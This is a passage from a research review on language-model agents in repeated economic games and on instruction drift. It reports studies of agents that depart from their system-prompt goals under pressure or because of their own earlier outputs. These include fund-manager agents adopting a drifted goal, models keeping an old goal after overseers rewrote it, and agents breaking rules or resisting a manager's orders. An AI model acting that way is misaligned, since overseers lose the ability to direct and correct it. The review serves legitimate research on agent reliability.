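A longer window adds text as well as old defections. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced most of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points each. For example, if the experimenters keep two real rounds, both agents enter round 200 seeing 78 invented rounds followed by the true results of rounds 198 and 199. In round 201, the result of round 200 joins the record and round 198 drops out, so a real defection stays visible for two rounds.

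The table shows cooperation rates in percent. For comparison, the last column gives the rate with an ordinary two-round window and nothing added.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | 40 real | 10 real | 2 real | Ordinary window of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 65.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 11.6 | 70.8 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
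| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

Cooperation recovered in all five models when the record kept only two real rounds, although the prompt was as long as before. The content of the record must therefore have caused most of the collapse. All five models also cooperated more than they did with an ordinary two-round window, so showing past cooperation seems to help more than hiding old defections alone.

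In the Traveler's Dilemma, the experimenters also tried invented records that mixed full cooperation with the lowest possible claims, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of its moves after a purely cooperative record and in 3.1% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated after either kind of record.

These tests changed the record for both players. Some of the recovery may come from the agent reading a friendlier record, and some from its partner reading one too and cooperating more in the real rounds. The invented rounds also replaced the agent's own defections, so an agent that merely continued its own pattern from the record would have recovered too.

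This also helps explain why cooperation recovered here but not after the memory wipe by Monoli and colleagues. These agents saw evidence of cooperation and had a partner that could respond to a friendly move, while the wipe only left a gap in the record of a partner that kept defecting.

### When only one player remembers

If both players have long windows, each one's reaction to old defections produces new defections for the other to remember. Liu and colleagues therefore also paired an agent with a window of 2 with an agent with a window of 80 in the Trust Game. The long-window agent cooperated less in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, the cooperation rates were 32.3% for the short window and 4.2% for the long one. Both agents played the same game, so the long window itself seems to make an agent less forgiving. However, the short-window agent was always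 Player 1, and payoffs in this game depend on role, which may account for part of the gap.

The three-player public goods game gave less consistent results. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short window played with two long-window agents, the short-window agent contributed in 37.7% of rounds and the long-window agents in 5.0%. With Llama-4-Scout, the figures were 90.7% and 89.8%. The mixed Llama groups also contributed more than groups of three short-window agents or three long-window agents. The Llama-4-Scout results do not fit Liu and colleagues' description of long-memory agents as spreading distrust through a group.

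A small fixed-history test by Pal and colleagues avoids this feedback between players because the models answered single questions about invented records. Besides the one-round records described earlier, the test used two-round records. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 always cooperated if both players had cooperated in the last round, whatever had happened the round before. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated 50 times out of 50 when it saw only that last round, but defected when the record also showed that its partner alone had defected the round before.

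### The effect of written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that gave only their move, without reasoning. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B in the Trust Game with a window of 80, where it cooperated in 100% of its moves without reasoning and 6.9% with it.

Reasoning hurt that model most in this game. Across the 28 pairings at the same window, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and equal in 7. Gemma is the clearest exception. In the public goods game, it contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

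Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of a long memory, because agents list past defections and use them to justify new ones. But in their results for Llama-3.3-70B, much of the gap between agents with and without reasoning appeared even when memory was short. With a window of only two rounds, the model cooperated in 100% of its moves without reasoning and in 50.8% with it, so about half of the gap was not due to long memory. The Llama agents that didn't reason also had no defections to forgive, because they played against copies of themselves and never defected. To test whether they would forgive a defection, experimenters would have to show both versions the same record of defections.

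The models' reasoning changed as the window grew. With two rounds visible in the Trust Game, Gemma proposed cooperating to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, it wrote in round 256 that it would keep mirroring its partner to secure "the consistent 4-point payoff". In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B with a window of 20 decided to contribute only once both other players did. This policy is cautious for one player, but if all three follow it, none of them will start contributing.

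Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand between windows of 2 and 80, while defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. On this measure, the agents wrote less about what they could gain together but did not become more suspicious. The share of forward-looking terms was also higher in the ten stable pairings than in the others, but those terms include "maintain cooperation" and "mutual benefit", which an agent that is already cooperating will naturally write.

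### Training a model to look ahead

Word counts can't show whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, so Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason that way. They collected reasoning texts from the public goods game, had another model score how much each one looked ahead, and kept 1,751 of the best for training. They then trained Mistral-7B on these texts. With a window of 80, its cooperation changed as follows:

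| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The training texts came only from the public goods game, so the model did not just memorize which label to choose in each game. But it may have simply learned to cooperate. Although the experimenters did not select texts by their final move, 98% of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation. The trained model was then tested against copies of itself, where two unconditional cooperators would do perfectly. Against a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator would lose every round. Only by testing the model against hostile partners could experimenters tell whether it had learned to weigh the future or to ignore its partner's record.

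### How a reasoning agent misreads tit-for-tat

A payoff-maximizing agent has to work out what kind of partner it is facing. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), who also tested benevolent and deceptive personas, tracked this process sentence by sentence in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The model played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds with the usual payoffs, a window of ten rounds and a stated 70% chance of another round. Every prompt asked which action would best serve the model's long-run interest.

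The model played 50 games against each of five scripted partners: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the partner's strategy and one about the model's next move. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

Against the partner that always cooperated, the model followed its instruction. Its average probability for the correct strategy rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to 100% in the last ten. Over the same period, its probability of defecting, which is the best reply to a partner that never retaliates, rose from 60% to 98%.

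Against tit-for-tat, cooperation is the best reply, and the model got worse as the game went on:

| Against tit-for-tat | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct strategy | 56% | 48% | 43% |

Over the same period, the model's probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. As mutual defections filled the window, the model increasingly took its partner for a constant defector. But the partner was playing tit-for-tat, so it defected only because the model had defected the round before.

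Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that the model could not always have identified its partner's strategy from the record. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the partner plays tit-for-tat, always defect or a triggered grim trigger. All three strategies make this record equally likely, so it gives the agent no reason to rule out tit-for-tat. The agent could test for tit-for-tat by cooperating once and watching the partner's next move. With these payoffs and a 70% chance of another round, the test loses one point against a constant defector and gains about 3.6 points on average against tit-for-tat. If a constant defector is the only alternative, the test is worth trying when the agent thinks there is at least a 22% chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat.

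In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds in which the model finished with the wrong strategy, it had identified the right one earlier in the same reasoning. It expressed less confusion in later rounds, whether or not its belief was correct, and rarely revised a wrong belief once it had settled on one.

Reasoning helped against the other four partners, which seems to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues. The table shows the probability of defecting before and after reasoning, for the four partners whose best reply never changes:

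| Partner | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27% | 83% | Defect |
| Always defect | 34% | 94% | Defect |
| Random | 32% | 87% | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% | Cooperate |

Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against every partner. Defection was the right choice against three of these partners, but not against the one that would have rewarded cooperation. In the games of Liu and colleagues, the players were copies of the same model and might also have rewarded cooperation, so the two studies may have found the same tendency.

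Counting defensive words in a model's written reasoning could miss much of its wariness. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that translates a model's internal activations into the words it is close to producing. In about 74% of rounds, this method found words for exploitation that never appeared in the written reasoning.

### Whether the record overrides the goal

An agent instructed to maximize long-run payoff should usually defect if its partner keeps defecting, and mutual defection is stable because neither player gains by changing a single move. The instruction does not require cooperation for its own sake. On this view, an agent whose cooperation falls from 92% to 21% is still following its instruction under new circumstances.

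The payoffs make this harder to accept for the games between copies. The table gives average payoffs per round with windows of 2 and 80 rounds:

| Model and game | Window of 2 | Window of 80 | If all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 189 | 114 | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 9.78 | 4.75 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 8.59 | 5.19 | 10 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
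| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 4.85 | 3.97 | 5 |

GPT-OSS-120B lost about half its payoff in the Trust Game although its instruction and its partner's abilities were unchanged. Trying to restore cooperation would have risked few points. An agent in mutual defection earns 4 points a round, so it loses at most 8 points by making two unanswered offers of cooperation. If the partner reciprocates, the agent gains 6 points a round, and with a 99% chance that the game continues after each round, it can expect about 99 more rounds. Even a 2% chance of success would justify the attempt, so an agent that defects for hundreds of rounds without trying is pursuing its goal badly.

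Qwen's loss was much smaller. Its cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but the study counts only a claim of 5 as cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, and an average payoff of 3.97 means that the lower of the two claims was usually about 4. Qwen's agents were mostly one step below the best outcome, whereas fully competitive play would have earned them 2 points.

However, an agent can pursue a goal badly while still being influenced by it. Gemma's reasoning in round 256 still gave payoff as the reason for defecting, though Gemma had narrowed the goal to protecting 4 points and had stopped looking for a way to get 10. The recovery after the record swap fits an agent that is still seeking payoff, because such an agent should cooperate with a partner that appears to have cooperated 78 times. The recovery would also fit an agent that had forgotten its goal and was continuing whatever pattern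 it saw.

Deciding between these readings requires comparing agents given different instructions, but Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same one. Pal and colleagues compared instructions, but only with records of a single round. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, even in the opening move. So a payoff goal can have a large direct effect after one round. Nobody has measured how much of that effect remains after 80 rounds of mutual defection. Until someone does, the collapse is better evidence that the agents pursued the goal with a poor strategy than that they lost the instruction.

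### Planted cooperators in larger groups

The record can also make a group more cooperative. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added scripted players that always contributed everything to ten-player public goods games. Each player started with 10 tokens and decided every round what share of its wealth to pay in. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, and the players kept their wealth for the next round. A token paid in returned only 0.3 tokens to its owner, but if everyone had paid in everything, the group's wealth would have tripled each round.

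Each group contained zero, one or two planted cooperators, and its other players all used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The experimenters also varied whether players saw each other's contributions or only the average, and whether they knew the game would last ten rounds. Three runs of each combination gave 108 games and 972 language-model agents.

Without planted cooperators, contributions began at around 55% of wealth and typically declined. In the statistical model's reference condition, they fell by about 3.1 percentage points a round. One planted cooperator almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose by about 1.2 points a round. These figures exclude the planted players' own contributions. Making individual contributions public slowed the decline about as much as one planted cooperator did.

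Hu and colleagues argue that the agents became no more generous. Before each move, every agent predicted what the others would contribute. Compared with agents in groups without planted cooperators, agents in groups with two of them underestimated the others' contributions by 5.0 points more and contributed 4.1 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues call the underestimation pessimism and the lower contributions free-riding.

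Most of this follows from simple arithmetic. In a group without planted players, the average agent contributes exactly as much as the average of its companions, so the two measures must add up to zero. Add two players who always give everything, and the remaining eight must fall short of their companions' average unless they give everything too. If those eight contribute an average share c, the shortfall is

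> (2 + 7c)/9 − c = 2(1 − c)/9

At c = 59%, the shortfall is 9.1 points, the sum of the two reported effects. An agent could become much more generous and still look like a free-rider on this measure. We can't learn anything about the agents from the existence of the shortfall, though we may learn something from how it divides between beliefs and contributions.

After round 10, the experimenters moved every agent to a single-round game with "9 new strangers". None of the strangers were planted cooperators, and each agent kept only its last written summary of its beliefs from the earlier record. The number of planted cooperators an agent had played with now made no significant difference overall. Contributions depended most on the model. DeepSeek contributed about 4 of 10 tokens on average, Gemini contributed much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

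The one exception was that GPT-4.1 agents contributed more to the strangers after games with public contributions and two planted cooperators. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a strategic mask persisting. It could also be chance, since they tested many combinations of conditions and this result was significant only at the usual 5% level.

The strangers test changed too much at once to show why the effect disappeared. The agents lost their record, their groupmates, the planted cooperators and any future rounds in which generosity might benefit them. In a single round, a player who wants to maximize its own tokens should contribute nothing, whatever it has learned about cooperation. A more informative test would remove the planted cooperators after round 10 and let the rest of the group keep playing with its record intact. If contributions stayed high, experimenters could then delete the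 record to see whether contributions fell.

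## How the agent's own earlier moves and words compete with the instruction

The agents that recovered when Liu and colleagues filled the record with invented cooperation may simply have been copying the moves the record attributed to them. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text that has repeated a pattern several times usually repeats it again. The models' tendency to continue such patterns, called induction, can lead an agent to repeat its own earlier outputs even when an instruction calls for something else.

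Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialize in copying. When the text reaches a point that resembles an earlier one, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier point and makes that token more likely to come next. Repeated games suit this mechanism because the request for a move is nearly the same every round. When each round is added to the same conversation, the agent's last move comes right after the previous request, so an induction head would make the agent more likely to repeat that move.

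### Scripted replies that break the instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured the strength of this pull in ordinary conversations. In the first message, the user told the model how to answer every question, for instance always with "USA", and then asked a factual question. The user never repeated the instruction. The experimenters wrote the model's next replies, all of which broke the instruction in the same way, for instance by answering "EU". After 1 to 50 such replies, the model wrote its own answer to a new question, and the experimenters scored whether it followed the instruction or the scripted pattern.

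Five of the thirteen main instructions called for a fixed output, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". The other eight set a fuller task, such as translating each question into Russian after a run of French translations, or writing in a casual style with emoji after a run of formal replies. Each of the 13 models answered 35 times per instruction at each of twelve conversation lengths.

Some of the results:

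| Model | Fixed outputs: compliance | Falls to half after | Fuller tasks: compliance | Falls to half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 replies |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 replies | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
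| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean of all 13 | 27% | – | 43% | – |

No model would answer "USA" to a chemistry question without being told to, so the compliance rates here are close to the instruction's direct effect. Compliance rates in a game would not be close to that effect, because many models cooperate without any instruction.

The two Llama models raise the average for fixed outputs considerably, and the other eleven average only 15%. The table of half-way points shows that nine of the thirteen models had fallen to half or below by the third scripted reply, which is far too fast for dilution to be the cause.

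The first version of the paper, from May 2026, is inconsistent. Six models are still above half after three replies according to the text, but only four according to the table. The paper gives GPT-5.2's compliance for fixed outputs without reasoning as 10% in one place and 17% in another. The tables attribute the half-way point of 43 replies to GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while the text attributes it to GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

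The averages also understate the problem for long games, because half of the twelve lengths tested were eight replies or fewer. A model that always complied after eight or fewer contrary replies and never after more would score 50%, even though it would disobey at 42 of the 50 possible lengths.

Compliance with fixed-output instructions was unrelated to scores on a science benchmark or an instruction-following benchmark, but it varied somewhat with training. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 saved at different stages of its training. After one contrary reply, the version trained only to imitate good answers complied 43% of the time. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 85%. By the sixteenth contrary reply, compliance had dropped to zero in every version.

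### Instructions that fit or oppose trained values

Some of the fixed outputs came in opposed pairs. In one version, the user asked for "I love being helpful" but the scripted replies were "I hate being helpful". In the other, the experimenters swapped the two sentences. Models followed the instruction 32% of the time when it asked for "I love being helpful" and 18% of the time when it asked for "I hate being helpful". The rates were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat".

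Most of this difference comes from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instructions that fitted its training 87% of the time and those that opposed it 6%. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but 4 points or less for eight of the thirteen models. Opus's overall average implies that it followed the neutral "USA" instruction about 60% of the time, so its trained values seem to have made it more likely to follow some instructions and less likely to follow others. However, each swap changed both the instruction and the pattern, so Opus may have favored the friendly instruction or just avoided repeating that it hates being helpful.

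The fuller tasks gave less clear results. When models had to express a liking or dislike for being helpful within a longer answer, the gap averaged 4 points and ranged from +48 for GPT-5.2 to −51 for Kimi K2. Opus's gap shrank to 1 point. These results are too mixed to conclude that an instruction to cooperate resists induction better than an instruction to defect.

### Varied replies and written reasoning

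Models may have done better on the fuller tasks because they had to think about each question, or because the scripted replies varied. Camassa and Shiller separated these explanations with two more tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as science or humanities in a single word, after a run of replies that were all "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences of facts on a set topic, after a run of facts on a different topic.

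| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Facts on a set topic (two versions) | 42%, 40% | 79%, 94% | 51%, 73% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied replies helped much more than engaging with the question did. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main source of robustness, which holds for these two models but not for the third, Llama. Llama obeyed the one-word instructions almost perfectly and the varied ones less often. Camassa and Shiller say Llama was already near the ceiling, but at 51% and 73% it had plenty of room to improve.

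Written reasoning raised compliance in both models tested with it. GPT-5.2's compliance rose to 64% for fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% for fuller tasks. Compliance by Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, rose from 2% to 68% for fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% for fuller tasks.

The reasoning texts that Hermes wrote before failing show two problems. In one case, it wrote that the user wanted "USA", called the earlier replies a mistake, said it would correct them, and then answered "EU". In another, it noted that its earlier translations were in French and concluded that the user must have meant French when asking for Russian. In this second case, the model still had the instruction but reinterpreted it to fit its earlier replies. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies a related effect, in which a single later sentence changes how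 a model interprets an instruction. In a game, an agent that sees ten of its own defections could similarly conclude that the experimenters never wanted unconditional cooperation.

A warning can reduce the influence of earlier replies. When Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that some replies would be scripted, five of them followed the "USA" instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3's fell from 100% to 52%. These rates come from only 15 answers at each length. If the warning works because the model stops treating the replies as evidence of how it should behave, it offers little help in a real game, where the agent chose its earlier moves.

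What a model writes just before it answers can also change the answer. When the experimenters asked models to predict whether they would follow an instruction to give a fixed output, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. Sonnet had predicted compliance only 5% of the time, so it may have matched its answers to its predictions. For GPT-5.2, the question may have been a reminder of the instruction. Asking agents to state their strategy with each move, as Monoli and colleagues did, could therefore change how they play.

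### Why an obedient record should help

A move in a repeated game is usually a single letter or word, and outputs of that form were the most fragile in nearly all of these models. An agent that has defected three times despite an instruction to cooperate may well defect again solely because of those earlier defections.

The scripted replies in Camassa and Shiller's conversations broke the instruction from the first turn, whereas an obedient agent builds up a record of following it. If an agent has cooperated as instructed for 20 rounds, induction from those moves also favours cooperation. Induction should therefore work against an "always cooperate" instruction only after the agent has first defected. This is an inference from conversations, as Camassa and Shiller did not test games, and none of the game experiments described so far isolates the effect.

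Robinette and colleagues found that after 50 obedient replies, compliance was still about 59% without the instruction, compared with 77.5% with it. The model's earlier replies could produce most of the obedience by themselves, so obedient play late in a game is weak evidence that the instruction still has a direct effect.

A simple formula illustrates why the timing of a departure might matter. Suppose the instruction counts as much as w obedient moves, and the agent's record contains a obedient moves and b departures:

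> P(obey) = (w + a) / (w + a + b)

In the experiment by Camassa and Shiller, a is zero, so compliance falls to half when b equals w. For fixed outputs, this gives a w of 2 for Kimi K2 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Agent's record | Chance of obeying, w = 2 | Chance of obeying, w = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 departure | 67% | 94% |
| 3 departures | 40% | 84% |
| 20 obedient moves, then 1 departure | 96% | 97% |
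| 20 obedient moves, then 10 departures | 69% | 78% |

Under this rule, one departure in round 1 does much more damage than one in round 21. The formula is only an illustration, since real models switched more abruptly for fixed outputs, and recent moves may count for more than old ones.

The agent's first departure from the instruction needs a cause other than its own record, such as a partner's defection, randomness in the model's choice, or a program that flips some moves, as in the games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues. A partner could provoke the first defection, and the agent's own record could then sustain later ones through induction.

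Outside games, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes two-turn tests in which an agent's first position tended to persist. After a neutral follow-up question, the model Kimi returned to compliance 62% of the time if it had broken a rule without pressure, but only 20% of the time if pressure over costs had led to the violation. Compliance also tended to persist. DeepSeek resisted a manager's order in the second turn 25% of the time if it had faced no pressure in the first, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted a manager's verbal pressure. The 95% figure may partly reflect selection, since it covers only cases in which the agent had already resisted once.

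The inference also has an exception, because a record of obeying a strategy rule such as tit-for-tat can work against the rule when it requires a change of move. If a partner that has always defected cooperates in round 40, tit-for-tat requires the agent to cooperate in round 41, but the agent's 39 defections in a row favour another defection.

An experimenter could test this with saved records of 50 rounds in which an agent obeyed an instruction to cooperate and its partner always cooperated. Changing one, three or ten of the agent's moves to defections, either early or late in the record, would show how many defections it takes to produce more. The experimenter should also give the same records to agents told to defect and to agents given no instruction. As a control, the prompt could attribute the agent's past moves to a previous player. If the defections then had less effect, the agent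 had been using its own past moves as a guide to how to act.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, such a record would also show that defecting earned 5 points and went unpunished. A better game would be one in which the agent loses points by departing from the instruction, whatever its partner does. Then neither the payoffs nor the partner's behavior would give the agent a reason to depart from it again.

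### Agents that switched moves every round

An agent's own record can also pull it away from its last move. In the study by Lorè and colleagues, pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, with a choice between A and B:

| Game | Both play A | A against B | B against A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
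| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The experimenters presented each game in six ways, for instance as a business, team or international-relations problem. In half of the 19,200 games, both players sent a one-sentence message before each move. The system prompt contained only the framing, the actions and the payoffs, so the agents had no persona or strategy rule. All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without messages, agents changed their move between one round and the next 63.8% of the time, and with messages 18.9%:

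| Model | Switched without messages | Switched with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% |

Random choice cannot explain how often Qwen and Granite switched moves. A player that chooses A with a fixed probability p, independently each round, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Trying to earn more points cannot explain the switching either. In Harmony, A earns more than B whatever the partner does, yet Qwen switched in 99.8% of transitions.

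Reciprocity fails as an explanation because of how the two players' moves line up. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move repeat it for ever, and if they open with different moves, they alternate out of step. Most Qwen pairs did neither:

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, same opening | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A |
| Tit-for-tat, different openings | A, B | B, A | A, B | B, A |
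| Most common Qwen pattern | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B |

In Harmony, both Qwen agents switched moves after every round in 591 of 600 games. They made the same move as each other in 434 of those games and opposite moves in the other 157. Copying the partner's last move would explain only the games with opposite moves, and doing the opposite of the partner's last move would explain only the games with matching moves. Always switching from one's own last move explains both, so the agents seem to have been reacting to their own previous moves.

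Lorè and colleagues mention that a tendency to avoid repeating the latest output would fit these results, but they did not test this by varying how the prompt presented earlier rounds. Induction in its simplest form would instead produce a run of identical moves. But once an agent has played A, B, A, B, induction could also help continue the alternation.

Such a habit could hide the effect of an instruction. Suppose one agent's persona makes it open with A, another's makes it open with B, and both alternate through round ten. They make different moves in every round, but each plays A five times, so their averages are identical.

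### What the replayed decisions show about messages

Messages generally made the agents switch moves less often, and this effect was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. In five others, all with social or team framings, messages made the agents switch more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages also raised the share of cooperative moves from 59% to 82% and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round.

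To find out how messages have this effect, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from the games with messages. They kept the earlier history fixed, changed only the current message, and read off the model's probability of choosing A. If these probabilities are p in one round and q in the next, the chance that the two moves differ is

> p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

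The squared term measures how far the agent's preference moves between rounds, and the other two measure its uncertainty within each round. If the agent's probability is 0.9 in both rounds, its expected switching rate is 18%, all from uncertainty. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the rate is 82%, mostly from the change in preference.

For Qwen, both the content of a message and its apparent source affected expected switching. The partner's actual message lowered it by 12.9 points compared with no message, and about two thirds of that reduction came from lower uncertainty. Irrelevant text about facts such as the colour of the sky lowered it by 7.4 points. When the experimenters presented the same irrelevant text as a message from the partner, switching rose by 8.2 points.

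These effects are small next to the 83-point drop in Qwen's switching during actual play. For Granite, whose switching fell by 73.5 points, the current message made almost no difference. Much of the benefit of messages therefore seems to come indirectly, through a steady record that messages help create and the agent then keeps to. Earlier messages, including the agent's own, could also have anchored its play, since the replays deleted only the current one. The current message might have had a larger effect in replays of games without messages, where the agents were still alternating.

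In another set of replays, the experimenters combined an invented last move by the partner with an invented message from the partner. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a message about maximizing the partner's own score raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just played A, but lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just played B.

Qwen also resumed alternating in games with messages when the experimenters removed one component of its internal activations while it chose its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had found this component by comparing cooperative and selfish messages. Qwen's switching rate rose from 6% to 70%, and it remained confident in each choice, so it was alternating rather than choosing at random. The experimenters did not try removing a random component, so disturbing the network at that layer may have caused part of the increase.

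## Assigned goals and prohibitions in trading, pricing and joint tasks

In a matrix game, an agent chooses between two moves, and each round adds a line or two to its record. An agent that manages a fund, sets prices or checks a colleague's work has many more options, and its record can run to tens of thousands of words. Its instruction usually sets a goal or forbids something, but the messages and results it sees later may give it reasons to do otherwise.

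### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift, or how far an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal in its system prompt. The study tested four models from 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused its design.

The agent manages the stocks of a fictional hedge fund. Its goal, stated once in the system prompt at the start of a growing conversation, is either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each round is one quarter of a year. The agent gets a budget and a list of stocks, looks up the companies' emissions, and buys and sells. The companies with fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so the agent can't serve both goals.

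The experimenters then pressured the agent with news articles and emails from investors and staff that argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to adopt it. For instance, a pension fund might complain that green investing was costing retirees money. Once the agent had bought the wrong stocks, further articles praised the new direction.

The weak version of the system prompt only stated the goal. The strong version added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal. The drift score is the share of the budget the agent invested as instructed in a run without pressure, minus the share it invested as instructed under pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

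With the weak wording and a profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 after 30 quarters, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With an emissions goal, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The strong wording nearly eliminated drift in both directions.

The scores for the weak wording probably overstate the effect of the pressure, because every run without pressure used the strong wording. An agent told only to maximize profits might have bought some green stocks even if nobody had written to it, since that instruction didn't rule out the other goal.

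In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to maximize profit until the fund reached 5 billion dollars, and then to switch to its real goal of cutting emissions by selling its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. In general, the agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they should have avoided.

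Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, nearly all the scores fell sharply, so dilution explains little of the drift. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, the scores rose with the number of random replies. This points to induction, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

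### Taking over another agent's record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models, a profit goal and an even more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift beyond small fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure.

The experimenters then gave each newer model a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten quarters under the same system prompt. In a second takeover test, the record showed GPT-4o mini pursuing a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters and then failing to switch to profit. In a third test, called goal reversal, each model played the first 15 quarters itself with a profit goal, and the experimenters then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions.

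| Model | After a drifted record | After a missed switch | After goal reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Incomplete return | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Partial return | Incomplete return | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Partial return | Incomplete return | Usually adopted the new goal |
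| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Incomplete return | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Incomplete return | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Incomplete return | Kept the old goal |

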